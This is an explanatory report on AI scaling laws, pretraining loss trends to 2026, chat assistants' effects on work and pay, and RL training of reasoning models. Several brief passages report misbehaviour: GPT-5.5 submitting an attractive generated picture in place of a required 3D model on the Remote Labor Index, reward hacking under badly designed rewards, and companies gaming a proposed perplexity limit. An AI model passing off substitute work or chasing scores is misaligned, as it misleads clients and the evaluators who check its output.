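These fitted numbers later turned out to be inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a chart in the original paper and fitted the formula again. Part of the problem was rounding, since the exponent of 0.28 should have been about 0.285. The fitting program had also stopped too early, as one of the original researchers confirmed. The error ranges in the paper were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The corrected formula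 from Besiroglu and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI, is

loss = 1.82 + 482 / *N*^0.348 + 2085 / *D*^0.366

| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (operations) | Loss, original fit | Loss, corrected fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 6 × 10²³ | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 6 × 10²⁵ | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 6 × 10²⁷ | 1.75 | 1.85 |
| No limit | No limit | No limit | 1.69 | 1.82 |

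The correction leaves less room for improvement. The loss for a model of Chinchilla's size is 0.25 above the floor in the original formula but only 0.16 above it in the corrected one. The correction also removes a contradiction. The original formula implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla used 20, and the paper's other two methods also pointed to about 20. The corrected formula gives about 20 as well.

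*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the main advice also holds under three ways of counting the models' parameters. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) identifies biases in the most widely used of the three fitting methods, which is a reason to distrust precise forecasts far beyond the data.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that GPT-3 and Gopher were trained on only one or two tokens per parameter, and that the Chinchilla ratio of 20 is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A company with millions of users also has to pay to run the model, so it may prefer a smaller one trained on more text. Meta reportedly trained Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times as many as the Chinchilla ratio implies, according to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024).

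### Why predictability mattered

Training a large model is expensive, and risky if nobody can predict the result. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. With a scaling law, a laboratory can train a series of small models, fit a curve to their results and forecast the large model's loss before paying to train it. Hoffmann's team chose Chinchilla's size based partly on experiments that each used less than a hundredth of the model's training compute. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute.

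Scaling laws let researchers predict the results of a large training run from much smaller ones, which few other kinds of research allow. A drug company can't predict the result of a full trial by testing a ten-thousandth of the patients. These predictions gave executives a reason to spend more each year and researchers a reason to expect progress without knowing what the next discovery would be.

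Sutton had already made the general argument in "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), writing that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He argued that researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a system because doing so helps in the short run and is satisfying. Over time, in his view, computing gets much cheaper, and methods that can use more of it overtake the hand-built ones. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and he recommended two general methods, search and learning.

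If Sutton is right, the economic implication is large, because developers would not need a separate theory of accounting, law or engineering to automate parts of each. AlexNet and AlphaZero fit his account well, but AlphaFold 2 fits it badly because its design includes knowledge of geometry and biology. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in "A Better Lesson" (2019) that people were still applying their ingenuity, only to different parts of the work. Convolution, for instance, is a human idea about how pictures work, and people still have to choose the network's design and prepare the data.

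The Transformer supports both sides of the argument over Sutton's "bitter lesson". Researchers had to invent it, and better designs have mattered a great deal. But it contains no rules of grammar, and its main advantage was that it could use more computing power. The lesson holds up as a claim about which human ideas last, but much less well as a claim that laboratories no longer need new ideas. Sutton has since criticised the reliance on language models.

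### Does a lower loss mean useful ability?

There is strong evidence that, over large changes in scale, models that are better at predicting the next token are also better at tasks customers care about, such as checking a contract. On the MMLU benchmark, where random guessing would score 25 percent, GPT-2 scored 32.4 percent, GPT-3 43.9 percent and GPT-4 86.4 percent, as Understanding AI reports. By 2025 GPT-4.1 had reached 90.2 percent. The practical limit is about 93 percent because some of the questions contain errors.

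Chinchilla and Gopher make a cleaner comparison because the same laboratory trained both on similar text with equal compute. Under the original formula, their losses differ by only about 0.06. Yet Chinchilla did better in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and averaged 65.1 percent to Gopher's 54.4 on a separate collection of varied tasks. It did worse in four subjects, including college mathematics and econometrics, so a lower average loss does not guarantee progress on any particular skill.

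A large gain in ability can produce only a small change in average loss because the average includes many easy tokens. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a hard question, which may make it worth more to a business than the other 999. If a model's probability for that token rises from 1 percent to 90 percent, its average loss falls by only ln 90 / 1,000, or about 0.0045.

Predicting when a particular ability will appear is much harder. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. The paper called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have forecast it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Believers in scaling took this as a sign that larger models would gain skills nobody had planned,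 while people concerned about safety worried that a developer might not know what a new model could do.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that scoring rules cause many of the sudden jumps in ability seen as language models grow. Suppose a model adds two numbers and gets each digit of the five-digit answer right with probability *p*, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁵. As *p* rises from 60 to 80 to 95 percent, the score for complete answers rises from 8 to 33 to 77 percent. A scoring rule that gave credit for each correct digit would show steady improvement. In one large benchmark, more than 92 percent of the supposedly emergent abilities that the three researchers examined appeared under two scoring rules that gave no partial credit.

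Coarse scoring rules explain much of why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models improve, but not all of it. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that on some tasks models stayed at chance until their loss fell below a threshold, and that the pattern remained under smoother scoring rules. Multiple-choice results are also hard to predict because a model's choice depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong options as well as the right one, and a scaling law for overall loss does not predict how these probabilities will change.

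Strict scoring often suits economic purposes, because one wrong digit makes an invoice wrong and one bad line can stop a program from running. Steady progress in the laboratory can therefore look sudden to a customer, who gets little use from a system until it can complete the whole job. Researchers can sometimes forecast specific skills too. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models with at most a thousandth of its compute, though it said some abilities remained hard to predict.

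People disagree about whether the loss reflected what was important about GPT-3. In the forum exchange *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, one participant argued that ordinary progress would have produced a similar model within a year or two. Another replied that GPT-3's impact "had nothing whatsoever to do with its perplexity on Penn Treebank", a standard set of test text. They were talking about different aspects of the model. Its loss was roughly on trend, but the trend gave no indication that it would learn tasks from its prompt.

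### Diminishing returns and the supply of text

The scaling laws predict diminishing returns. In the original Chinchilla formula, the first hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.12, and the next lowers it by only 0.06. Sceptics therefore expect a slowdown. Supporters answer that gains in usefulness need not shrink as fast as gains in loss, and that progress in computing has always come from multiplying computing power. Both points are fair, but continuing to multiply compute becomes expensive. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs was growing about 2.4 times a year. At that rate, the cost would rise from $1 billion to $80 billion in five years.

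The supply of text is also limited. Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Will we run out of data?* (2024) that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people, with wide uncertainty, and that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that a model with one trillion parameters should be trained on about 21 trillion tokens, which is not much more than the 15 to 18 trillion in the largest training sets whose size is public. They calculated that a model with ten trillion parameters should be trained on about 216 trillion tokens, which is most of Epoch AI's estimated supply.

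Developers have several ways to get more training from a limited supply of text. Repeating the same text up to about four or five times works almost as well as using new text, but further repeats help less. Developers can also filter out poor material or use existing models to write new training examples. Generated text is most useful where software can check it, as with programs and mathematics. Without such checks, models may pick up errors from one another's output. Reinforcement learning also reduces the need for text, because models produce new training data by practicing tasks.

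The limit also depends on how much compute a laboratory uses in one run. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10²⁶ operations would need a model with about 900 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens, which is within reach of existing datasets. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less compute than that, and often far less (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). The shortage of text is therefore a serious obstacle to endless growth in pretraining, but has not yet stopped progress.

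### Compute and better algorithms

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading models grew by a factor of four to five each year from 2010 to 2024. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that, over a similar period, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by 2.8 each year. Together, the two trends increased what researchers call effective compute by a factor of 11 to 14 each year. The paper attributes more of the performance gains over the period to growth in actual compute than to algorithmic progress.

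The effects of better algorithms and greater scale are difficult to separate, because some algorithms are much better than older ones only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce the measured gains by testing individual innovations. Most of the improvement they could account for came from replacing recurrent networks with Transformers. This advantage grew with the size of the training run, so a laboratory limited to small experiments would have gained much less from the change. This is good evidence for a modified version of Sutton's argument, in which the most valuable inventions are the ones that make better use of scale.

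According to 机器之心, Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and later co-founded Anthropic, now says that better algorithms have become the main source of growth in models' capabilities. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier with training runs below 10²⁶ operations, only about 300 times the compute used to train GPT-3. He still considers chips important because laboratories need large amounts of compute for experiments, generating data and reinforcement learning. But total training compute has become a poor guide to how good a model is, and a forecast based only on the largest run's compute would have missed much of the progress made in 2026.

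### Pretraining in 2025 and 2026

In early 2025 it was reasonable to think that pretraining was yielding diminishing returns. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4o but had a mixed reception, and developers were getting faster gains from reinforcement learning. Outsiders had little direct evidence because laboratories kept their models' losses secret.

That changed in November 2026, when *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of the company's own code that the models had not trained on. The losses fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that they improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years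 later. So the people who thought OpenAI's pretraining had stalled were largely right about that period.

Then the losses began to fall quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluator METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The researcher Sebastian Raschka concluded in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) that pretraining has not reached a plateau, which is correct as a description of 2026.

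It is less clear how long the faster pace will last. In *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, the commenter gw (2026) thinks OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up its pretraining for two years, and applied the research it had accumulated in that time all at once. If so, a similar jump won't happen in the next two years. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the shape of the graph might come from how OpenAI made its measurements. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI acknowledges having little test data.

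*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on December 4, reports Anthropic's losses, which help narrow down the reasons for OpenAI's sevenfold acceleration. The two companies use different scales, so only the trends are comparable. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, according to 机器之心, and an unreleased model reached 0.225 in November. The loss therefore fell by about 0.02 a year for the first three years and 0.04 a year since. Because Anthropic's losses also fell faster in 2026, a simple measurement error at OpenAI is a less likely explanation. But Anthropic's pace only doubled, which makes it more likely that part of OpenAI's acceleration was catching up.

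### Perplexity as a yardstick

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the data to support his proposal that AI companies adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and go beyond each limit only when they can better understand and monitor their models. He does not say where the first limit should be. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for agreed limits of this kind a week later, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

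Perplexity is a useful measure because it covers many abilities in one number, developers can calculate it before reinforcement learning begins, and it does not hit a ceiling as quickly as an exam like MMLU. Pachocki also uses it to forecast, and expects further transformative capabilities when OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). An unreleased OpenAI model was at 0.732 in November. At the pace since February 2026, the company would enter that range in early 2027, while at the earlier pace it would take another year and a half. But the forecast doesn't cover which capabilities to expect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, responded to the graph by saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

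Kaplan agrees that the loss is an excellent research tool and useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objects to relying on it as a limit, mainly because it leaves out what a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's models illustrate the problem. The scores below, reported by 机器之心, come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

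| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A loss limit set between 0.876 and 0.902 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

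Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its loss look worse with almost no downside, for example by changing how it lowers the learning rate at the end of training. Customers would not notice, because they don't choose a model for its low loss. His third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push laboratories to use more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue high scores for their own sake. He would keep the loss as an early warning and add tests of finished models and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

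Capability scores also do not show as large an acceleration in 2026 as OpenAI's losses do. One possible reason, proposed by METR and described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. The index had sped up earlier, while OpenAI's losses were barely changing. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the speedup to April 2024, after which the best score rose almost twice as fast as before, and links it to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

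In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress happens outside pretraining by studying models whose parameters anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52 percent as fast as among the best downloadable models overall, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' private models. If it does, freezing pretraining would roughly halve the speed of progress, and the remaining progress would come from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

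## Chat assistants at work: experiments and deployment

Chat assistants are language models that developers have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. In trials, office workers finish writing and analysis tasks much faster with an assistant. Effects on pay and total employment have been much harder to find, although hiring of young people has weakened in the American occupations most exposed to AI.

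### From predicting text to following instructions

Pretraining teaches a model to continue a document, which often doesn't help the user. Given the line "Write a polite email refusing a refund", GPT-3 might add similar instructions instead of writing the email, because such lines often appear in lists of exercises. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, in three stages.

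1. Contractors wrote good answers to thousands of prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using the same next-token loss as in pretraining.
2. The model then wrote several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and contractors ranked them. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a score.
3. The model answered further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely.

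The reward model learns from pairs of answers. If it gives answer A a score of *a* and answer B a score of *b*, its estimate of the probability that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + *e*^−(*a* − *b*))

Scores of 2 for A and 1 for B give a 73 percent probability that the contractor prefers A. The loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the contractor did prefer A, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if the contractor preferred B. In the second case, training moves the two scores closer together or reverses them. Most people find it easier to pick the better of two emails than to write a perfect one, and this method turns their choices into the single number that reinforcement learning needs.

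The score is an estimate of what people like, and it is least reliable for answers unlike those the contractors ranked. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty that grew as the model's answers became less like those of the version that imitated the contractors. Without the penalty, training could produce strange answers that score well but are useless.

Contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters. For the full-sized model, the extra training took less than 2 percent of the compute OpenAI had used for pretraining. Researchers could not have forecast the improvement from scaling laws for loss, because it did not come from predicting ordinary text better.

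### ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the professional exams

OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way and released it on November 30, 2022. GPT-4 followed on March 14, 2023. Generative AI reached about 53 percent of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported that GPT-4 scored in the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam, the qualifying test for American lawyers. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had scored in the bottom tenth. GPT-4 also did well on university entrance tests, advanced school exams in biology and history, and sommelier theory exams. OpenAI had not trained it specifically for any of these tests, although a minority of the questions had appeared in its training text.

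Earlier systems had each beaten experts at one task. CheXNet looked for pneumonia, and AlphaZero needed a separately trained copy for every game. Anyone forecasting the effect on the economy had to guess how many tasks engineers would build systems for and how long each system would take. With GPT-4, a user could move from contract law to biology by typing a different question. This was direct evidence for the third claim in the case for epochal growth, that improvement would extend to most of the tasks people do for pay.

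The exam results were weaker evidence about jobs. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that OpenAI's comparison group included many people who had already failed once. He estimated that GPT-4 scored at about the 62nd percentile among first-time candidates overall, and at about the 42nd on essays. An exam also supplies all the relevant facts and a clear question, whereas a lawyer has to get the facts from a client who may leave some out. People still had good reason to be impressed by a pass, since licensing bodies use the same exams to decide whom the public can trust.

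Training on human feedback barely changed these scores. GPT-4 averaged 73.7 percent on multiple-choice exam questions before this stage and 74.0 percent after it. The model had already gained its knowledge in pretraining, and feedback made that knowledge easy to use.

### Trials with office workers

The two best-known early trials tested models that are now several generations old. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023) recruited 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, managers and grant writers. Each did two short writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release or a delicate email to staff. A random half got access to ChatGPT before the second task. They finished it in 40 percent less time than the other half, and graders who did not know who had used ChatGPT rated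 their work 18 percent higher. People who had done badly on the first task gained the most.

Because access to ChatGPT was assigned at random, the difference is strong evidence that the software caused the gain. But the tasks took only 20 to 30 minutes and required no knowledge of a particular employer, its customers or its past mistakes.

In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer-support agents at a company that sells business software. The company gave the agents a tool, built on a version of GPT-3, that suggested replies during live chats. Agents got the tool at different times, so the economists could compare those who had it with those still waiting. Across 5,172 agents, the tool raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 percent on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents improved by about 30 percent, while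 the most experienced gained little speed and the quality of their work fell slightly. Managers chose the order in which agents got the tool, so the comparison is less reliable than one based on random assignment, but it covers months of ordinary work.

Newer models help more, though the yearly improvement is modest. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) ran a randomised trial with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Participants did tasks such as evaluating vendor contracts, analysing an experiment or building a project chart, working alone or with one of 13 language models of different ages and sizes. Tasks took about 26 minutes on average and paid $15 each, or $30 if an expert grader gave the result at least 5 out of 7.

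Access to any of the models raised basic earnings per minute by 81 percent. Each additional year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8 percent, or roughly two minutes of a 25-minute task. At that rate, the time would halve in a little over eight years. The estimate is fairly uncertain because dividing 500 people among 13 models and a control group leaves fewer than 40 in each group. Merali attributes 56 percent of the yearly gain to greater training compute and the rest to better algorithms, but the measured effect of compute could easily be due to chance.

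The trial probably understates how much current models can help a worker, because participants could only exchange text with a chatbot. On tasks that required several steps with other software, the benefit was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Agents that operate such software themselves are now common.

Merali's most surprising result was that, on the analytical tasks, people working with a model produced work of about the same quality however good the model was. They averaged about 4.35 out of 7, compared with 3.5 for people without AI and above 6 for the strongest models working alone. People improved weak models' drafts but made strong models' drafts worse, even though a higher grade would often have doubled their pay.

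If this holds outside the trial, companies that give employees a strong model will get only part of its value and have a growing reason to let the model do some tasks alone. Merali extrapolates the time savings to a gain of about 20 percent in US productivity over a decade. That would be a large effect for one technology, but it is only about 1.8 percent a year.

As in radiology, the time saved on one task is a much smaller share of the whole job than of that task. Whether the employer produces more depends on how people use that time.

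### Pay and hiring outside the trials

Denmark has unusually good records for answering that question. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links a late-2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official data on their monthly pay and hours. The workers came from 11 occupations that chatbots are especially likely to affect, including accounting, teaching, journalism and software development.

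The two economists compared how pay and hours changed for people who adopted chatbots and for similar people who did not, a method called difference-in-differences. If adopters' pay had risen 6 percent after ChatGPT's release and the others' pay 5 percent, the estimated effect would have been 1 percent. The actual estimates were close to zero, and precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2 percent two years after the release. Even people who used a chatbot daily showed no gain.

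Work did change in ways that do not show up in pay records. Where employers encouraged chatbots, provided a company version and trained people to use it, 93 percent of workers had tried one and 19 percent said they saved more than an hour a day. Eighty-five percent of users said they spent the time they saved on other job tasks. Some of those tasks were new, such as checking the chatbot's output. Workers who adopted chatbots were also somewhat more likely to move into better-paid occupations, though too few moved to raise average pay.

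Comparing workers and workplaces that used the technology with those that did not gives better evidence about cause than a simple trend, but weaker evidence than a trial, because people chose whether to adopt. The comparison would also miss an effect that reached both groups, such as every employer hiring less because it expected AI to improve. Pay can also stay flat while output rises, particularly if workers keep their time savings to themselves or employers keep the profit. The records end in December 2024, before the large improvements of 2025 and 2026.

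More recent American data show a change for young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how many of their tasks language models could speed up. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15 percent.

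Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by 6 percent. Employers mainly hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work. This pattern is consistent with AI replacing junior staff.

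Brynjolfsson and colleagues nevertheless describe their results as early indicators and do not claim to have measured a causal effect. Some of the differences between exposed and less exposed occupations began before ChatGPT. The gap shrinks when they account for the education an occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records, which overrepresent large firms. Higher interest rates, which discourage hiring, are another possible cause, but the same economists argue in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that rates are a poor explanation for why entry-level hiring fell so much more in exposed occupations.

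A more serious difficulty comes from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard found the same weakness in early-career employment in exposed occupations, but found it was no worse at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. Something other than employers' adoption of chatbots was therefore probably responsible in Denmark up to the end of 2024. American evidence that separates firms by adoption points the other way. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2026), cited in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026), find declines in junior employment. However, they measure adoption by job advertisements that mention AI skills, and Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that such advertisements show who uses a chatbot.

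### Tests on complete pieces of work

Employment data lag behind the technology, so researchers also give models real assignments and check whether the results are good enough to use. OpenAI's GDPval, released in 2025, covers 44 occupations. Experienced professionals supplied tasks from their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and other professionals compared the models' work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. In the first results, the best model matched or beat the expert nearly half the time. In later results, the top model did so about 74 percent of the time.

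Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1* now ranks models on these tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866 points, and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro is third with 1,856. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 10-point lead means winning about 51 percent of comparisons, so the best models are closely matched. The points do not measure how often a model beats professionals.

The Remote Labor Index is a harder test, with longer and more varied projects. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects completed by freelancers on the Upwork marketplace, including architectural plans, animated advertisements, audio editing and data analysis. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives a median working time of 11.5 hours and a median price of $200. Human evaluators compare a model's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable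 client would accept the model's work.

| Model | Scores published | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

The November scores come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable*, and the July scores from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of the early rise came from a better test set-up. The first tests allowed $30 of computing per project, while Fable 5 had up to $150, more professional software and a second model that criticised its drafts. Even so, the best score rose from one project in forty to two in five in about a year.

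People are still needed to evaluate this kind of work. For a bathroom renovation, GPT-5.5 had to build a 3D model and produce a realistic picture from it. Its 3D model was malformed, and it submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge would have passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3 percent.

A lower success rate raises the cost of each usable project. If every attempt costs $150 and 15.8 percent succeed, each usable project costs about $950. At a success rate of 41.3 percent, the cost falls to about $360, which is less than the average project price of $633 but more than the median of $200. The client must also pay someone to identify the failed attempts, and that may take much of the expertise the client hoped to avoid buying.

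Even a perfect score on the Remote Labor Index would leave much of a freelancer's job untested, because the index excludes projects that require talking with the client and the brief already states what the client wants. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect AI to become more useful as its scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index improve. But they argue that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to show that AI can do whole digital jobs.

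Epoch AI, where both of them work, therefore tried models on its own staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and research planning. The models had to find the background information themselves. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two in the title. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. An incomplete report can still save time, but a person has to notice what is missing and add it.

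OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that freelance demand was shifting between kinds of work and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Those projects may be bigger for other reasons, so the comparison does not show that AI enlarged them.

### Prices, revenue and added output

The cost of a given level of AI ability falls quickly. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall benchmark score of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best model two months earlier, at about 15 percent of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

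The price of the best available model has fallen much less. GPT-4 cost $60 per million output tokens when it came out in 2023. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both cost $40, down from $50 for their predecessors (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*). Newer models may also write far more tokens for each task, so a lower price per token doesn't necessarily reduce the cost of a task.

Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis (2026), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, document rapid price declines across the market. They estimate that, in the short run, a 10 percent price cut raises a model's use by only slightly more than 10 percent. On that estimate, lower prices alone would barely change total spending, so rapid growth in spending must come mainly from better models, new uses and new customers.

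Revenue at the leading AI companies grew at historically fast rates in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Customers do not usually increase their spending on a product that fast unless they find it useful, so this growth is some of the best evidence that AI is valuable outside the laboratory.

An AI company's revenue is not the same as the output it adds to the economy. GDP counts the value each business adds, which is its sales minus what it buys from other businesses. Suppose a law firm bills $1,000 for reviewing contracts and buys nothing from other businesses, so it adds $1,000 to GDP. It then spends $100 on an AI model, and its lawyers finish work earlier. If the AI company has no suppliers, it adds $100, but the law firm now adds only $900, so the total is still $1,000. Output rises if the lawyers use the time they save to do more work that clients want. It also rises if AI improves the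 service, although statisticians may find the improvement hard to measure.

Some of the revenue also replaces spending on older software or freelancers. But revenue can understate the benefits too, because many people use chat assistants for free or would pay more than they do. Stanford HAI estimates this extra value to American consumers at $172 billion a year by early 2026. That is equivalent to about half a percent of GDP, though GDP does not include it.

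Investment in AI affects GDP sooner than productivity gains do. Global corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025, and a new American data centre counts towards US output while it is being built, except for imported chips and other equipment. A construction boom can therefore raise growth for several years before anyone knows whether the models will make other businesses more productive.

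## Reasoning models and mathematics

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. In 2024 such models began to do well in school mathematics contests, and in November 2026 a mathematician working with one proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. Mathematics suits this training because software can check the results. Most paid work can't be checked this way, so forecasts of fast growth depend partly on how well the models' skill carries over to it.

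### Training on answers that software can check

InstructGPT learned from a second network's estimate of what people would like, but some problems can be scored without an estimate. If a model is asked how many whole numbers below 1,000 are divisible by 7 but not by 5, a short program can compare its final answer with the right one, 114, and award 1 point for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, software can run the model's code on test cases.

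The best-documented example comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how they took a pretrained model and trained it on problems of this kind without first showing it worked solutions. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and each attempt gets a score relative to the rest of its group:

score = (points − group average) / group standard deviation

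Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The average is 0.25 points, and the standard deviation, a measure of how much the points vary, is 0.433. Each right answer scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one scores about −0.58. Training then makes every token in the two right attempts more likely and every token in the six wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these scores. A cap keeps one lucky attempt from changing the model too much. With a cap of 20 percent, a common choice, if a token started with a probability of 10 percent, training stops rewarding further increases once the probability passes 12 percent.

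A correct attempt scores higher when fewer attempts are correct. If only one attempt in eight is correct, it scores +2.65. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from them, so developers need problems that the model can solve only some of the time.

The method gives every step in an attempt the same score, so a mistake in an attempt that reaches the right answer still gets +1.73, and a good step in a failed attempt gets −0.58. Over many thousands of problems, though, good steps appear more often in successful attempts, so training reinforces them on balance.

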